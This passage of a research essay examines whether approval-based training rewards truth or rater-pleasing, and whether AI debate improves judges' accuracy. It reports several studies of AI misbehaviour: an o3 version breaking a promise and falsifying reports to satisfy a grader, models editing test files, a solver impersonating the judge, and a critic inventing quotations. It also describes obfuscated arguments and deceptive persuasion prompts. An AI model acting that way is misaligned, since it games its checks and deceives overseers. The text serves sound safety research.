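With g = 10 and c = 5, correctness yields 2 points per unit if the grader can always recognize it, 1 point if the grader can recognize it half the time, and nothing if the grader never can. If the model lacks the information it needs, c is effectively infinite and correctness yields nothing, however good the grader is.

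| | Reward model saw the story | Reward model didn't see the story |
|---|---|---|
| **Model saw the story** | Accuracy above 70% | Not tested |
| **Model saw only the beginning** | Not tested | Accuracy about 50% |

Because Chandna and colleagues restored the story to both models at the same time, their results don't show how much each model's access contributed. If only the reward model had seen the story, accuracy would still have been limited to about 57%. If only the answering model had seen it, accuracy might have improved a little, because it may be easier to write a coherent argument for the true answer. But without the story, the reward model would have scored an invented quotation as highly as a real one.

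Developers can check both conditions before training. They can ask the starting model each question many times and see whether it ever gets the right answer with sound reasoning. If it does, training has correct answers to reinforce. They can also have the reward model score pairs of correct and incorrect answers written in the same style. If the correct answers don't score higher on average, there is no reason to expect further optimization against that reward model to make the model more accurate.

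### Knowing the answer or predicting the rater

Training on many subjects might favour learning about raters, even if knowing the truth earns more approval on each individual question. A model that learns what raters believe, check and like can use that knowledge to gain approval on every subject, whereas learning chemistry helps it with questions about chemistry.

Suppose that becoming correct in one subject takes 5 units of effort and adds 10 points on that subject's questions. Learning to predict the raters takes 40 units but adds 6 points in every subject. If the training data cover five equally common subjects, predicting raters adds 30 points in total, or 0.75 per unit of effort, compared with 2 per unit for correctness. With 100 subjects, it adds 15 per unit. Predicting raters adds more per unit than correctness once there are at least 14 subjects.

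The Alignment Research Center's 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* examines this possibility. In its main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. The owners watch the vault through a camera and train the system to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. A thief might take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the picture looks normal. The system might detect the theft even though nobody watching the camera could.

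The owners can train the system only on cases in which they think they know the answer. The system can do well on these cases by reporting the information it has or by predicting what a person looking at the camera picture would believe. If the owners label every training case correctly, the two strategies give identical answers during training. They differ only when someone fools the camera, which is when the owners most need an honest answer.

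When some of the labels are wrong, training more directly favours predicting what humans believe. Suppose raters are right about 90% of the training questions. A model that always reports the truth will match 90% of their labels, while one that predicts the raters perfectly will match them all. Raters with a partial truth advantage make such mistakes, so a model that always reports the truth won't get the highest possible approval from them.

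### Reward-seeking during a real training run

It is hard to tell from ordinary behaviour whether a model is doing what its developers want or what it expects a grader to reward, because the two usually coincide. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research separated them by changing what models believed about the grader (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

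Researchers trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, which described a grader that preferred one coding style and developers who preferred another. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The documents never described how AI models behaved, so the copies had no examples to imitate. If each copy then wrote code in the style its own grader was described as preferring, the researchers could attribute the difference to the copies' beliefs about the grader.

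The researchers first tested the method on three versions of an open OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right party, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader in three of four sets of tasks. The original model already favoured the grader, and they think the additional training hadn't fully overcome this.

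They then examined four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that was meant to improve its abilities and included no safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader when its preferences conflicted with those of users, OpenAI's leadership or European Union law. Behaviour changed comparatively little over the run when the conflict did not involve the grader, which makes it less likely that the later versions had simply become better at remembering the documents.

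In another experiment, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, but it couldn't complete its coding task without the tool. The documents described either a grader that rewarded completing the task and leaders who wanted honesty, or the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded completing the task | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
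|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. In one example the researchers selected, the late version reasoned that OpenAI's leaders would treat a broken commitment as a failure, but that the grader would run the tests and mark an incomplete task as failed, so it made the promise and broke it. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar difference between the early and late versions.

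Before reading any documents, the late version broke its promise about as often as it did after reading documents that described a grader rewarding task completion. It may already have been acting as if graders rewarded task completion. When it believed the grader rewarded honesty, it became more honest than the early version. Whether a model of this kind tells the truth depends on what it expects the grader to reward, so a more accurate grader could make it more truthful.

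Training that rewarded cheating had a similar effect. Højmark and colleagues tested two models that had learned to pass coding tests by changing the test files. On short Python tasks, average sensitivity to the grader's preferences rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5. The documents didn't mention test files, so the models seem to have learned something broader than how to change them.

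The study examined only one production training run and mostly used short programming tasks. The graders were automatic, so the study didn't measure whether o3 had learned to predict human raters. The documents might also have made the grader seem more important than the other parties, although that wouldn't explain why the same documents had a larger effect on later versions. Still, the study shows that a model's beliefs about its grader can become more influential as reinforcement learning continues.

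### The effect of varied training

*Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to study when reinforcement learning favours reasoning about reward over learning each task separately. It hypothesises that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. Even if a model rarely reasons about reward at first, enough variety can make such reasoning the dominant strategy by the end of training.

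The reason is how often the model practises each strategy. Suppose a developer can run 100,000 training attempts, split evenly among the kinds of task. With 10 kinds, the model gets 10,000 attempts to practise a skill that works on only one of them. With 1,000 kinds, it gets 100. In both cases, it can improve a strategy that works on every kind during all 100,000 attempts.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler et al., 2026) develops a more general theory, Trait Selection Decomposition, which separates the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The theory predicts that, for the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking.

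But some ways of finding the truth also work across subjects. Checking a calculation, looking for counterexamples and comparing sources can help with chemistry, history and programming. If learning such methods took the same 40 units as learning to predict raters and added 7 points per subject instead of 6, varied training would favour the truth-seeking methods. Varied training favours whichever general strategy, truthful or deceptive, earns the most approval for the effort, which again depends on whether graders can recognize correct answers.

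Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, also cautions in *Fitness-Seekers* that training is far from certain to produce models that pursue reward or something closely related to it. Inoculation prompting may help prevent such models. In this technique, developers tell a model during training that an exploit is allowed, so the model can use it without learning to ignore its instructions. Højmark and colleagues regard this as a partial solution that can still have unwanted effects.

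### Why persuasion may require the truth

Knowing the correct answer can make it easier to predict raters, because it helps predict what they will find by checking. True claims are also more likely to pass unanticipated checks. Suppose a true answer passes any one check 95% of the time, perhaps because raters sometimes make mistakes, and an invented answer passes 80% of the time. Then 77% of true answers pass five independent checks, but only 33% of invented ones do. Training a model to persuade raters therefore strongly favors learning the truth when its answers face many different checks.

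Studying has the same advantage in the classroom example, where it raises both marks. The advantage is weaker when raters make few or predictable checks, as Wen and colleagues' programmers did.

A model may also learn the truth without reporting it. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that raters favour the true answer on 63% of questions and the false one on the rest. The model predicts raters perfectly and gives whichever answer they prefer, and it is equally likely to know the truth whichever answer that is. If training raises the share of questions on which it knows the truth from 60% to 90%, the share on which it knows the truth and states it rises from 38% to 57%, but the share on which it knows the truth and gives the false answer also rises, from 22% to 33%.

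To prevent this, developers would need to base rewards on the model's knowledge instead of raters' beliefs, perhaps by reading that knowledge from its internal activity. Wen and colleagues tried one such method, called probing. Probing had detected flawed programs almost perfectly when researchers had deliberately trained a model to write them, but it did little better than chance on programs from Wen and colleagues' own trained model. The probe may have missed the model's knowledge of the errors, or there may have been no such knowledge to find.

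## What a rival's rebuttal changes

A model may give the false answer that raters prefer even when it could give the correct one. In debate, a second model is rewarded for pointing out that answer's errors to the rater, so a different answer may be the most likely to win approval.

Without an opponent, optimization selects the answer a with the highest approval, A(a). With an opponent, it selects the answer with the highest approval after the most damaging reply r:

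highest over a of (lowest over r of A(a, r))

Suppose a false answer would score 80 points on its own and a true one 70. The best reply to each would lower the false answer's score to 40 but the true answer's only to 65. A model trained against a capable opponent therefore learns to give the true answer, whereas it would learn to give the false one if trained alone.

### Harder to lie than to refute a lie

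*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems by having two agents debate before a human judge. The agents answer a question and take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Each agent chooses its own answer, and both may choose the same one, so the rules don't force either agent to lie.

The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether this holds in a particular setting. This differs from the claim that the truth has an advantage in ordinary ratings, because a false answer can be more persuasive than the truth and still be easy to refute. For example, Costello and colleagues' corrective conversations more than reversed the average effect of the false arguments, although the misleading side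 didn't get to reply.

The number of turns can matter too. In one of Irving and colleagues' examples, Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. A judge would choose Alaska if the debate ended with Alice's objection, but Bali if it included Bob's reply.

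### The argument from complexity theory

Complexity theory classifies problems by the resources a computer needs to solve them. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. They give the debaters unlimited computing power.

If one AI system presents an answer with evidence, the judge can settle problems in NP, whose solutions, like a completed sudoku, are easy to check but may be hard to find. Debate lets the judge settle whether a claim survives every possible reply, and each further round allows another layer of replies. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal debate can solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE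 includes all of NP, as well as perfect play in Go with a limited number of turns.

For example, a judge can't count the prime numbers below a billion, but can make Alice prove her count. Alice says how many there are in total and how many are in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong too, so Bob picks that half and Alice splits it again. After about 30 splits they disagree about a single number, which the judge can check.

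The judge may not have to read much. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, analyse a debate in which one debater writes out every step of a computation and the other points to a step it says is wrong. For a computation with about a million simple logical steps, the judge reads 23 bits, 20 to identify the step and three to check it.

These proofs assume that debaters play optimally and can find any flaw, however much computing it takes, and that the judge never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues call their complexity results analogies and don't expect practical systems to solve everything in PSPACE. They warn that if one debater is much stronger, it may tell lies that the other can't refute. Human judges may make mistakes even when the debaters are well matched. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues,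 2026) found that tricks of presentation moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them.

### Adding rebuttal to the approval model

In the earlier model of approval, half the candidate answers are correct, correct answers score 0.2 higher on average, and the scores of wrong answers vary 1.2 times as much. Only 21% of answers that score 3.85 are correct.

Suppose that an opponent replies to every candidate before the rater scores it. The reply takes one point from 80% of false answers. It also takes one point from 20% of true ones, because a skilled opponent can sometimes make a good answer look bad. True answers now win 69% of random pairs, up from 55%. Among answers with a final score of 3.85, the correct share rises from 21% to 47%.

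Rebuttal multiplies the odds that a top-scoring answer is true by at most about four. An answer that has lost a point seldom still has a very high score, so nearly all the top answers are ones that kept their point, which 80% of true answers and 20% of false ones do. But false answers' scores are more widely spread, which lowers the odds of truth toward zero as scores rise and eventually outweighs any fixed factor. With rebuttal, 21% of answers are correct at a score of 5, and 6% at a score of 6.

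The table shows the accuracy of best-of-N when the developer selects by the score after rebuttal.

| Candidates (N) | Without rebuttal | With rebuttal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 52.5% | 59% |
| 10 | 49% | 68% |
| 100 | 37% | 65% |
| 10,000 | 13% | 42% |

Rebuttal raises the best N from 3 to about 20 and makes selection much safer. But at N = 10,000, picking the top-rated answer is still worse than picking one at random.

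Selection also favours false answers that the opponent can't refute. They make up 20% of all false answers, but 84% of the false answers with a final score of 3.85. Refuting more false answers helps more than making each rebuttal stronger. If a successful rebuttal lowered an answer's score by ten points instead of one, the share of correct answers at 3.85 would rise only from 47% to 51%. If the penalty stayed at one point but the opponent could refute 95% of false answers, the share would rise to 69%.

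The benefit also depends on how the errors are distributed. With exponential errors, the same one-point rebuttal raises the level at which accuracy plateaus from 55% to 68%. With power-law errors, it makes almost no difference at very high scores, because losing one point barely changes a score of 100.

These figures all depend on the assumption that convincing falsehoods are as easy to refute as clumsy ones. This may be too optimistic, since a falsehood skilful enough to fool a rater may also be hard for an opponent to expose. If the opponent found rebuttals for only 20% of the false answers near the top, the same rate as for true ones, the share of correct answers at 3.85 would stay at about 21%.

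### When the reply changes no scores

Roger (2024) argues in *Open consultancy* that letting a lone adviser choose which answer to defend can work better than debate. In one of his models, the true side is more convincing on average, but a judge's reaction to any particular argument is very noisy, and the adviser can't predict the noise. He also assumes that putting two arguments side by side doesn't change how convincing either is, and he calls his assumptions somewhat unrealistic.

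If the true argument has an edge of 0.2 and each side's score has independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1, a judge who compares the two arguments picks the true one only about 56% of the time. The lone adviser does better because it can't predict the noise, so it always defends the true side, which has the higher expected score. If it could predict the noise perfectly, it would defend whichever side was going to score higher, which is also the true side about 56% of the time. So if replies change no scores, debate does no better than one adviser who is free to choose a side.

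Akbir Khan, who led the debate study, objected that an argument's persuasiveness depends on the protocol and the judge. He could write plausible arguments that the square root of 3 is rational and that it is irrational, and a non-expert who saw only one might accept it. In debate, the judge has to choose between them, and each debater can attack the other's proof. The truth might then have a large advantage, even if it had none when the judge saw one argument at a time.

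Roger agreed that interactions between arguments are often important, and that open consultancy will probably work less well than debate for very smart AI systems. He thought only experiments could show when this starts to matter and for which tasks. Another researcher pointed out that debaters can choose their answers too. If the reward for winning a debate also trains the model's choice of answer, the model learns to pick the answer it is most likely to defend successfully. Roger accepted that debate would then have the same benefit as open consultancy.

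### Competition without rebuttal

Two models can compete for approval without answering each other. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for real products, election statements for real candidates, and social media posts reporting news stories. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 people, who read two competing messages and chose between them.

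One training method taught the model to imitate the messages most of the audience preferred. Another method, text feedback, also taught it to predict what the audience thought of each message. GPT-4o then checked the messages against the original product description, biography or article.

The table shows the results for text feedback. The win rate is how often the audience preferred the trained model's message to the original model's. The misleading messages contain misrepresentation in the sales task and disinformation in the other two.

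| Task and model | Win rate after training | Misleading messages, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% and 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% and 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% and 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% and 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% and 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% and 5.5% |

El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric in the election statements and encouragement of harmful behaviour in the social media posts. Problems increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and measure, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. The exception was disinformation in Llama's posts, which fell.

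Most messages were still accurate after training, and some of the increases were small. The simulated audience seems to have been a reasonable guide to people's preferences, at least for Llama's sales pitches, where people chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%).

A rival could easily have refuted some of the false claims. In one example, the trained model described a watch case as soft, flexible silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. A rival that had read the description could have pointed this out, but it could only write its own pitch. The audience's choice therefore worked much like an ordinary preference comparison in RLHF. El and Zou didn't test a version in which rivals could reply, so their results don't show how much deception rebuttals would have prevented.

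### Flaws that neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, tested debate with people as debaters and judges. They found that on physics questions, a dishonest debater could often build a long argument that contained a fatal error. Both debaters knew the conclusion was wrong, but neither knew where the error was. They call this an obfuscated argument.

One example is a debate about RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two unknown primes. An honest debater can use a standard test to prove that the number isn't prime. The dishonest debater says that the number has no prime factor smaller than some number X, and none larger than X. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater would have to factor the number to know which. The dishonest debater can also say that the honest proof contains an error, and claim not to know where.

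Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate, because a judge might understand that testing whether a number is prime is much easier than finding its factors. The physics arguments had no such obvious difference. To build such an argument, the dishonest debater repeatedly adds a relevant claim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. If the answer is wrong and the claims are independent, the chance that ten of them are all true is about 1 in 1,000. Each claim sounds reasonable, but at least one is almost certainly false, and the debater can use it to support the wrong answer.

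Checking a sample of the steps barely helps. Suppose an obfuscated argument has 1,000 steps, one of them wrong, and the judge checks 100 at random. The judge misses the error 90% of the time. If the argument was equally likely to be honest or obfuscated beforehand, finding no error raises the chance that it is honest from 50% to only 53%.

The judge can't reject arguments just for being long, because honest ones can be long too. An expert may know an answer from experience, but a layperson needs an explanation without the expert's shortcuts. Barnes and Christiano wrote out two honest physics arguments, and each already had about 30 parts when it was less than half complete.

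Obfuscation shows the weakness of assuming that debaters have unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if debaters can compute only for polynomial time, the judge can trust debate only for problems in MA, a version of NP in which the checker can use random choices. In practice, this limits debate to conclusions that the debaters have enough computing power to verify.

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed rules under which an honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even if its opponent uses exponentially many. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that people could judge. For a large computer program, that would mean documenting how and why every part works.

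### Estimating instead of locating errors

An obfuscated argument succeeds because the honest debater has to say which step is wrong. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol that removes this requirement. One model, the prover, splits its claim into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover picks one of the smaller claims, says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low, and splits that claim in the next round. A human judges the final claim. The prover gains in proportion to the estimator's error, but only if it was right about the direction.

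Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten smaller ones, exactly one of which is false, and neither model can tell which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. The prover will probably pick a true one, for which the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover obfuscates again in the next round, the error will be about 1 point. The prover therefore gains very little, even if the estimator never finds the flaw.

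Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that on average the estimator can win against a dishonest prover without using much more computing power, provided each claim is split into only a few parts. Each additional part multiplies their bound on the estimator's computation by about eight.

But the estimator can also defeat a true argument by giving low probabilities to many of its parts. To win, an honest prover therefore needs a stable argument, meaning one where small doubts about the parts don't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If each part is wrong with probability at most ε, the chance that the conclusion changes must be at most ρ × ε, where a smaller ρ means a more stable argument.

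For example, suppose a drug counts as working if most studies support it, and two-thirds do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to change the majority. If a random quarter were wrong, each supporting study would have a 25% chance of being wrong and the conclusion would certainly change, so ρ is 4. If only 50 of 99 studies supported the drug, one wrong supporting study would be enough, so each would need only a 2% chance of being wrong, and ρ is 50. A proof with 100 necessary steps has a ρ of 100 if the prover presents all the steps at once.

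An honest prover loses if it can find only unstable arguments, even if its answer is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this necessary because the protocol cannot distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. Losing some true answers to screen out more false ones may be worthwhile, judging by the approval model. If rebuttal took a point from 99% of false answers and 60% of true ones, 65% of the answers that scored 3.85 would be correct, compared with 47% under the original assumptions. But the developer would lose many good answers, which matters most when the truth depends on a long chain of reasoning.

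A July 2026 revision of the paper corrected an error in the main theorem and changed the definition of stability, which now uses the overall probability that each part is wrong instead of conditional probabilities. The proof also requires the honest prover to know the answers to the smaller claims, so the protocol doesn't help when the model has a correct intuition that it can't break down.

### Challenging fragile arguments

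In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) simplify the protocol. When Alice splits her claim into smaller ones, Bob can either choose one of them to debate next or show that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case Alice loses.

Suppose Alice says that two-thirds of the papers on a subject support her claim, when in fact fewer than half do. She must then have described at least a sixth of all the papers falsely. If Bob checks a random paper from those she says support her, he has at least a one in four chance of finding a false description. If she instead says that 50 of 99 papers support her, she may have described only one falsely, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The rules therefore let him object that her argument is too fragile.

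With three levels of splitting and a one in four chance of following the lie at each level, Bob traces it to the end in at least 1 of 64 debates on average. About 190 repetitions would catch Alice with 95% probability. If she split each claim into 99 parts, a full check would cover about 970,000 claims.

In Li and colleagues' protocol, honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and this guarantee applies to every question. In prover-estimator debate, the guarantee against false claims holds only on average across questions, and the estimator's winning strategy depends on what the prover does. Li and colleagues expect their protocol to be easier to train for this reason.

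They also prove that no protocol can do substantially better on the same problems if it treats human judgment as a black box, learning only the judge's answer to each question. To handle more fragile arguments, researchers would need to use some known structure in how people judge.

### Whether training finds the rebuttal

Even if a winning reply exists, training may not produce a debater that finds it. Irving and colleagues worry that debaters could learn to be honest, lose the ability to expose lies because they no longer encounter any, and then be beaten by a debater that starts lying again. Training against older versions of the opponent sometimes prevents such cycles.

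Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, study debaters that don't know the judge's standards and have to learn them from verdicts. They construct problems that opposed debaters can never learn, but that cooperating debaters can learn after a fixed number of mistakes. The cooperating debaters choose the arguments whose verdicts they will learn the most from, while opposed debaters choose arguments to win.

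Mistaken verdicts can also do more damage than mistaken labels do in ordinary learning, where a good algorithm's error rate eventually approaches the share of labels that are wrong. In debate, the learner sees only who won, never the correct answer. Lechner and colleagues construct problems on which the best learner makes d mistakes in total if the judge is always right, but at least some constant times d × k if the judge is wrong k times. With d = 20, for example, 50 wrong verdicts could lead to on the order of 1,000 wrong answers. This is a worst case, and typical problems may lead to far fewer.

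## Experiments that raise optimization pressure with and without a rival

Experiments can test how far these theoretical results apply to ordinary language models. The most useful ones make advisers more persuasive in steps, both with and without an opponent, and measure accuracy at each step.

### Assigned and chosen sides

In many of these experiments, the researchers give a lone adviser the correct answer half the time and the incorrect one the other half. If the judge accepts correct advice with probability c and incorrect advice with probability w, the judge is right with probability

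(c + 1 − w) / 2

A perfectly persuasive adviser has c = w = 1, so the judge is right half the time. Enough persuasive skill therefore makes this kind of consultancy useless, even if the truth is much easier to argue for.

In approval training, the model chooses its own answer rather than being assigned a side, so if the judge accepts everything, accuracy is how often the model chooses correctly. That might be 95% of the time if approval usually favours the truth, or 20% if it usually favours falsehood. Experiments with assigned sides measure how well a judge resists a misleading adviser, but not how often optimization would produce one.

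### Selecting the most persuasive arguments

Khan and colleagues assigned advisers their sides in both debate and consultancy. They took hard questions from QuALITY, a reading test based on long stories, and paired each correct answer with the most tempting incorrect one. A tool checked the advisers' quotations against the story and marked exact matches, and the researchers told judges to trust only those. Consultants could write 300 words per round and debaters 150 each, so judges read about the same amount in both arrangements.

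The researchers increased optimization pressure with best-of-N sampling. An adviser wrote N versions of an argument, and GPT-4-Turbo, which had no access to the story, picked the one it rated most likely to convince the judge. The table shows how often judges chose the correct answer with N = 16.

| Judge | No adviser | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
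| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Model judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. The main human trial used only the best-of-16 advisers, so it shows that debate beat consultancy at one level of optimization pressure, but not how people respond as the pressure rises.

Khan and colleagues suggest that RLHF had already made the models good at defending correct answers and poor at defending incorrect ones. Optimization then had more room to improve the defense of incorrect answers, for example by finding deceptive arguments. In debate, the opponent could answer those arguments.

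The judge may also have been too agreeable. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) report in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* that GPT-4-Turbo agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. If consultants defend each side equally often, such a judge can be right at most 60% of the time. Taking the majority of several verdicts raised accuracy by 4 percentage points in debate but slightly lowered it in consultancy, which suggests that the judge kept making the same mistakes there.

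Debate also depended on the quotation tool, since judges were less accurate when advisers could argue but not quote. Judges were most accurate when they saw quotations without arguments, so the arguments themselves helped the incorrect side somewhat. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified evidence, a debater could invent a different story in which its answer was correct.

### Training debaters against copies of themselves

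Arnesen and colleagues used the same kind of reading task, again with hidden stories and assigned sides, but trained the advisers instead of selecting their best arguments. They first fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo to act as the judge, using verdicts people had given in earlier debates and consultancies. Before fine-tuning, the model had agreed with consultants 72% of the time. With the judge fixed, they then trained Llama-3-8B to persuade it. One version learned by debating copies of itself, and another learned as a consultant with no opponent.

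Both the debater and the consultant became more persuasive. The debater's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%, and the consultant went from convincing the judge in 36% of cases to about 50%. Judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points in debate and showed no clear trend in consultancy. Unlike in the experiment by Khan and colleagues, consultancy didn't get worse. The less agreeable judge may explain this, although the two experiments also used different models and methods.

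After training, the debater quoted 96% more words from the story. The trained consultant seemed to quote fewer, and 98% of the quoted material in its second speech was repeated from its first. Arnesen and colleagues also had GPT-4o, which had played no part in training, judge the speeches. The correlation between win rates with the original judge and with GPT-4o was 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for consultants, so the consultants may have learned tricks that worked mainly on the judge they trained against.

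The opponent's replies seem to have contributed little to these results. Arnesen and colleagues tested two setups in which separate consultants defended the two answers without seeing each other's arguments. The table shows average accuracy over all stages of training.

| What the judge read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two consultants, scored separately and then combined | 72% |
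| Two consultants, side by side | 75% |
| Two debaters who could reply to each other | 77% |

Seeing both sides accounts for 7 points of the 9-point gap between a single consultant and debate. The other 2 points may not come from rebuttal, because the debaters had also trained with an opponent, which may have discouraged empty arguments. The judge was about as accurate after one-turn debates, in which neither debater could reply, as after two-turn debates. These models may have been too weak to refute each other well, or the judge may have ignored their refutations.

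Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, made debaters more persuasive by improving their prompts. DebateQD, their method, starts with 35 short prompts in seven styles, such as logic, flattery and deception. The prompts compete in debates about QuALITY stories, with assigned sides. After each round, DebateQD drops the worse half of the prompts in most styles, and a language model writes variations on the rest. After 20 rounds, in a setting with ten questions, prompts that won more debates also led to more accurate verdicts on new questions, with a correlation of 0.89.

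The experiment had no lone adviser for comparison, so it can't show how much the opponent contributed. The correlation may also be inflated because one of the seven styles contained prompts the researchers had deliberately kept bad. Prompts selected to win debates often did as well on new questions as prompts selected to help the judge find the truth. But in one of the longer runs, deceptive prompts overtook logical ones in the last two rounds. Reedi and colleagues advise against optimizing for persuasion alone because it can reward deception.

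### An adviser that chooses its own answer

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) came closer to ordinary approval training because its adviser wasn't assigned a side. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a language model replaces the human rater. The researchers, mostly at Google DeepMind, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics problems. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed frozen and could solve about 67% of the problems itself.

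The model wrote a solution, and the judge voted eight times on whether its final answer was correct. The model's reward was the share of favourable votes. In debate, the same model also played a critic, which wrote a short argument against the solution before the judge voted. The critic's reward was the share of votes against the solution. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure accuracy.

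Without a critic, accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to add comments impersonating the judge or a critic to its solutions. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments when training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial.

With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level. A model rewarded directly for correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues consider this stability more important than the higher peak, because a developer without correct answers to check against wouldn't know when to stop optimizing.

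Some of the stability may have come from slower learning. The researchers set the learning rate in debate to a quarter of the rate they used without a critic, and only half of the debate training examples taught the model to solve problems. At any given step, the solver had therefore been through less optimization in debate. But in preliminary trials, fixed critics did no better than no critic, so the critic's learning seems to have mattered.

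Competition without rebuttal didn't help in another test, where the judge compared two solutions that the model had written to the same problem. The model learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge assessed each solution alone. Arnesen and colleagues did find a benefit from reading two consultants side by side, but one of their consultants always defended the correct answer. A model's two solutions can both be wrong, and then the comparison can only reward the more convincing one.

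### When the critic misleads the judge

A critic can exploit the judge too. In early trials without a word limit, Kenton and colleagues' critic wrote longer and longer objections and won on nearly every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. The researchers think debate training will probably lead to this unless developers restrict the players. Limits of up to 150 words prevented it but left the critic less room to explain subtle errors.

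The critic also ignored instructions to be honest. One prompt told it to confirm correct solutions and criticize only important flaws. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was correct, but later it rarely did, because conceding earned no reward. It learned to criticize skipped steps in the solution and ambiguous wording in the problem.

The researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. The critic then often invented quotations or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge was easily persuaded. Letting the solver reply made the judge's verdicts more reliable, and the solver became almost as accurate as it had been with the stronger judge and no reply. Adding a reply made no difference with the stronger judge, whose verdicts were already reliable after a single critique.

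In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained the critic on the correct verdicts. It quickly learned to recognize wrong solutions but improved only slowly at persuading the judge of the truth. So a rival that knows an answer is wrong may still be unable to lower the answer's score, which weakens the hope that the judge will automatically benefit from an opponent's greater knowledge.

Kenton and colleagues compare their results with a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which debate training made the solver more accurate but the critic increasingly fooled the judge with false objections. That experiment used easier problems, which the starting model could mostly solve, so its developers had to limit the model's reasoning. Kenton and colleagues think their own setting was more realistic because both the solver and the critic had more to learn. Debate improved the solver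 in both experiments, but the results differed on whether the judge stayed reliable.

### Four cells of an image

Irving and colleagues tested debate in 2018 with a judge that saw only a few pixels of an image. An August 2026 experiment extended this test by also studying a lone adviser and varying the optimization pressure. Because the judge was a small image classifier and there were few possible moves, the researchers could calculate the best move instead of relying on training to find it.

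The adviser saw a whole image divided into 36 cells, assigned it one of ten classes, and revealed four cells to the judge. The judge, trained on random sets of four cells, then scored each class. In consultancy, the adviser chose the class and the cells that together got the highest score. There are 58,905 ways to choose four cells, so this is like best-of-58,905 for each class. In debate, the adviser and an opponent took turns choosing cells, and the opponent tried to lower the score of the adviser's class.

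The adviser could name any class. Like a model trained for approval, it gained from naming the correct class only if the judge gave that class the highest score.

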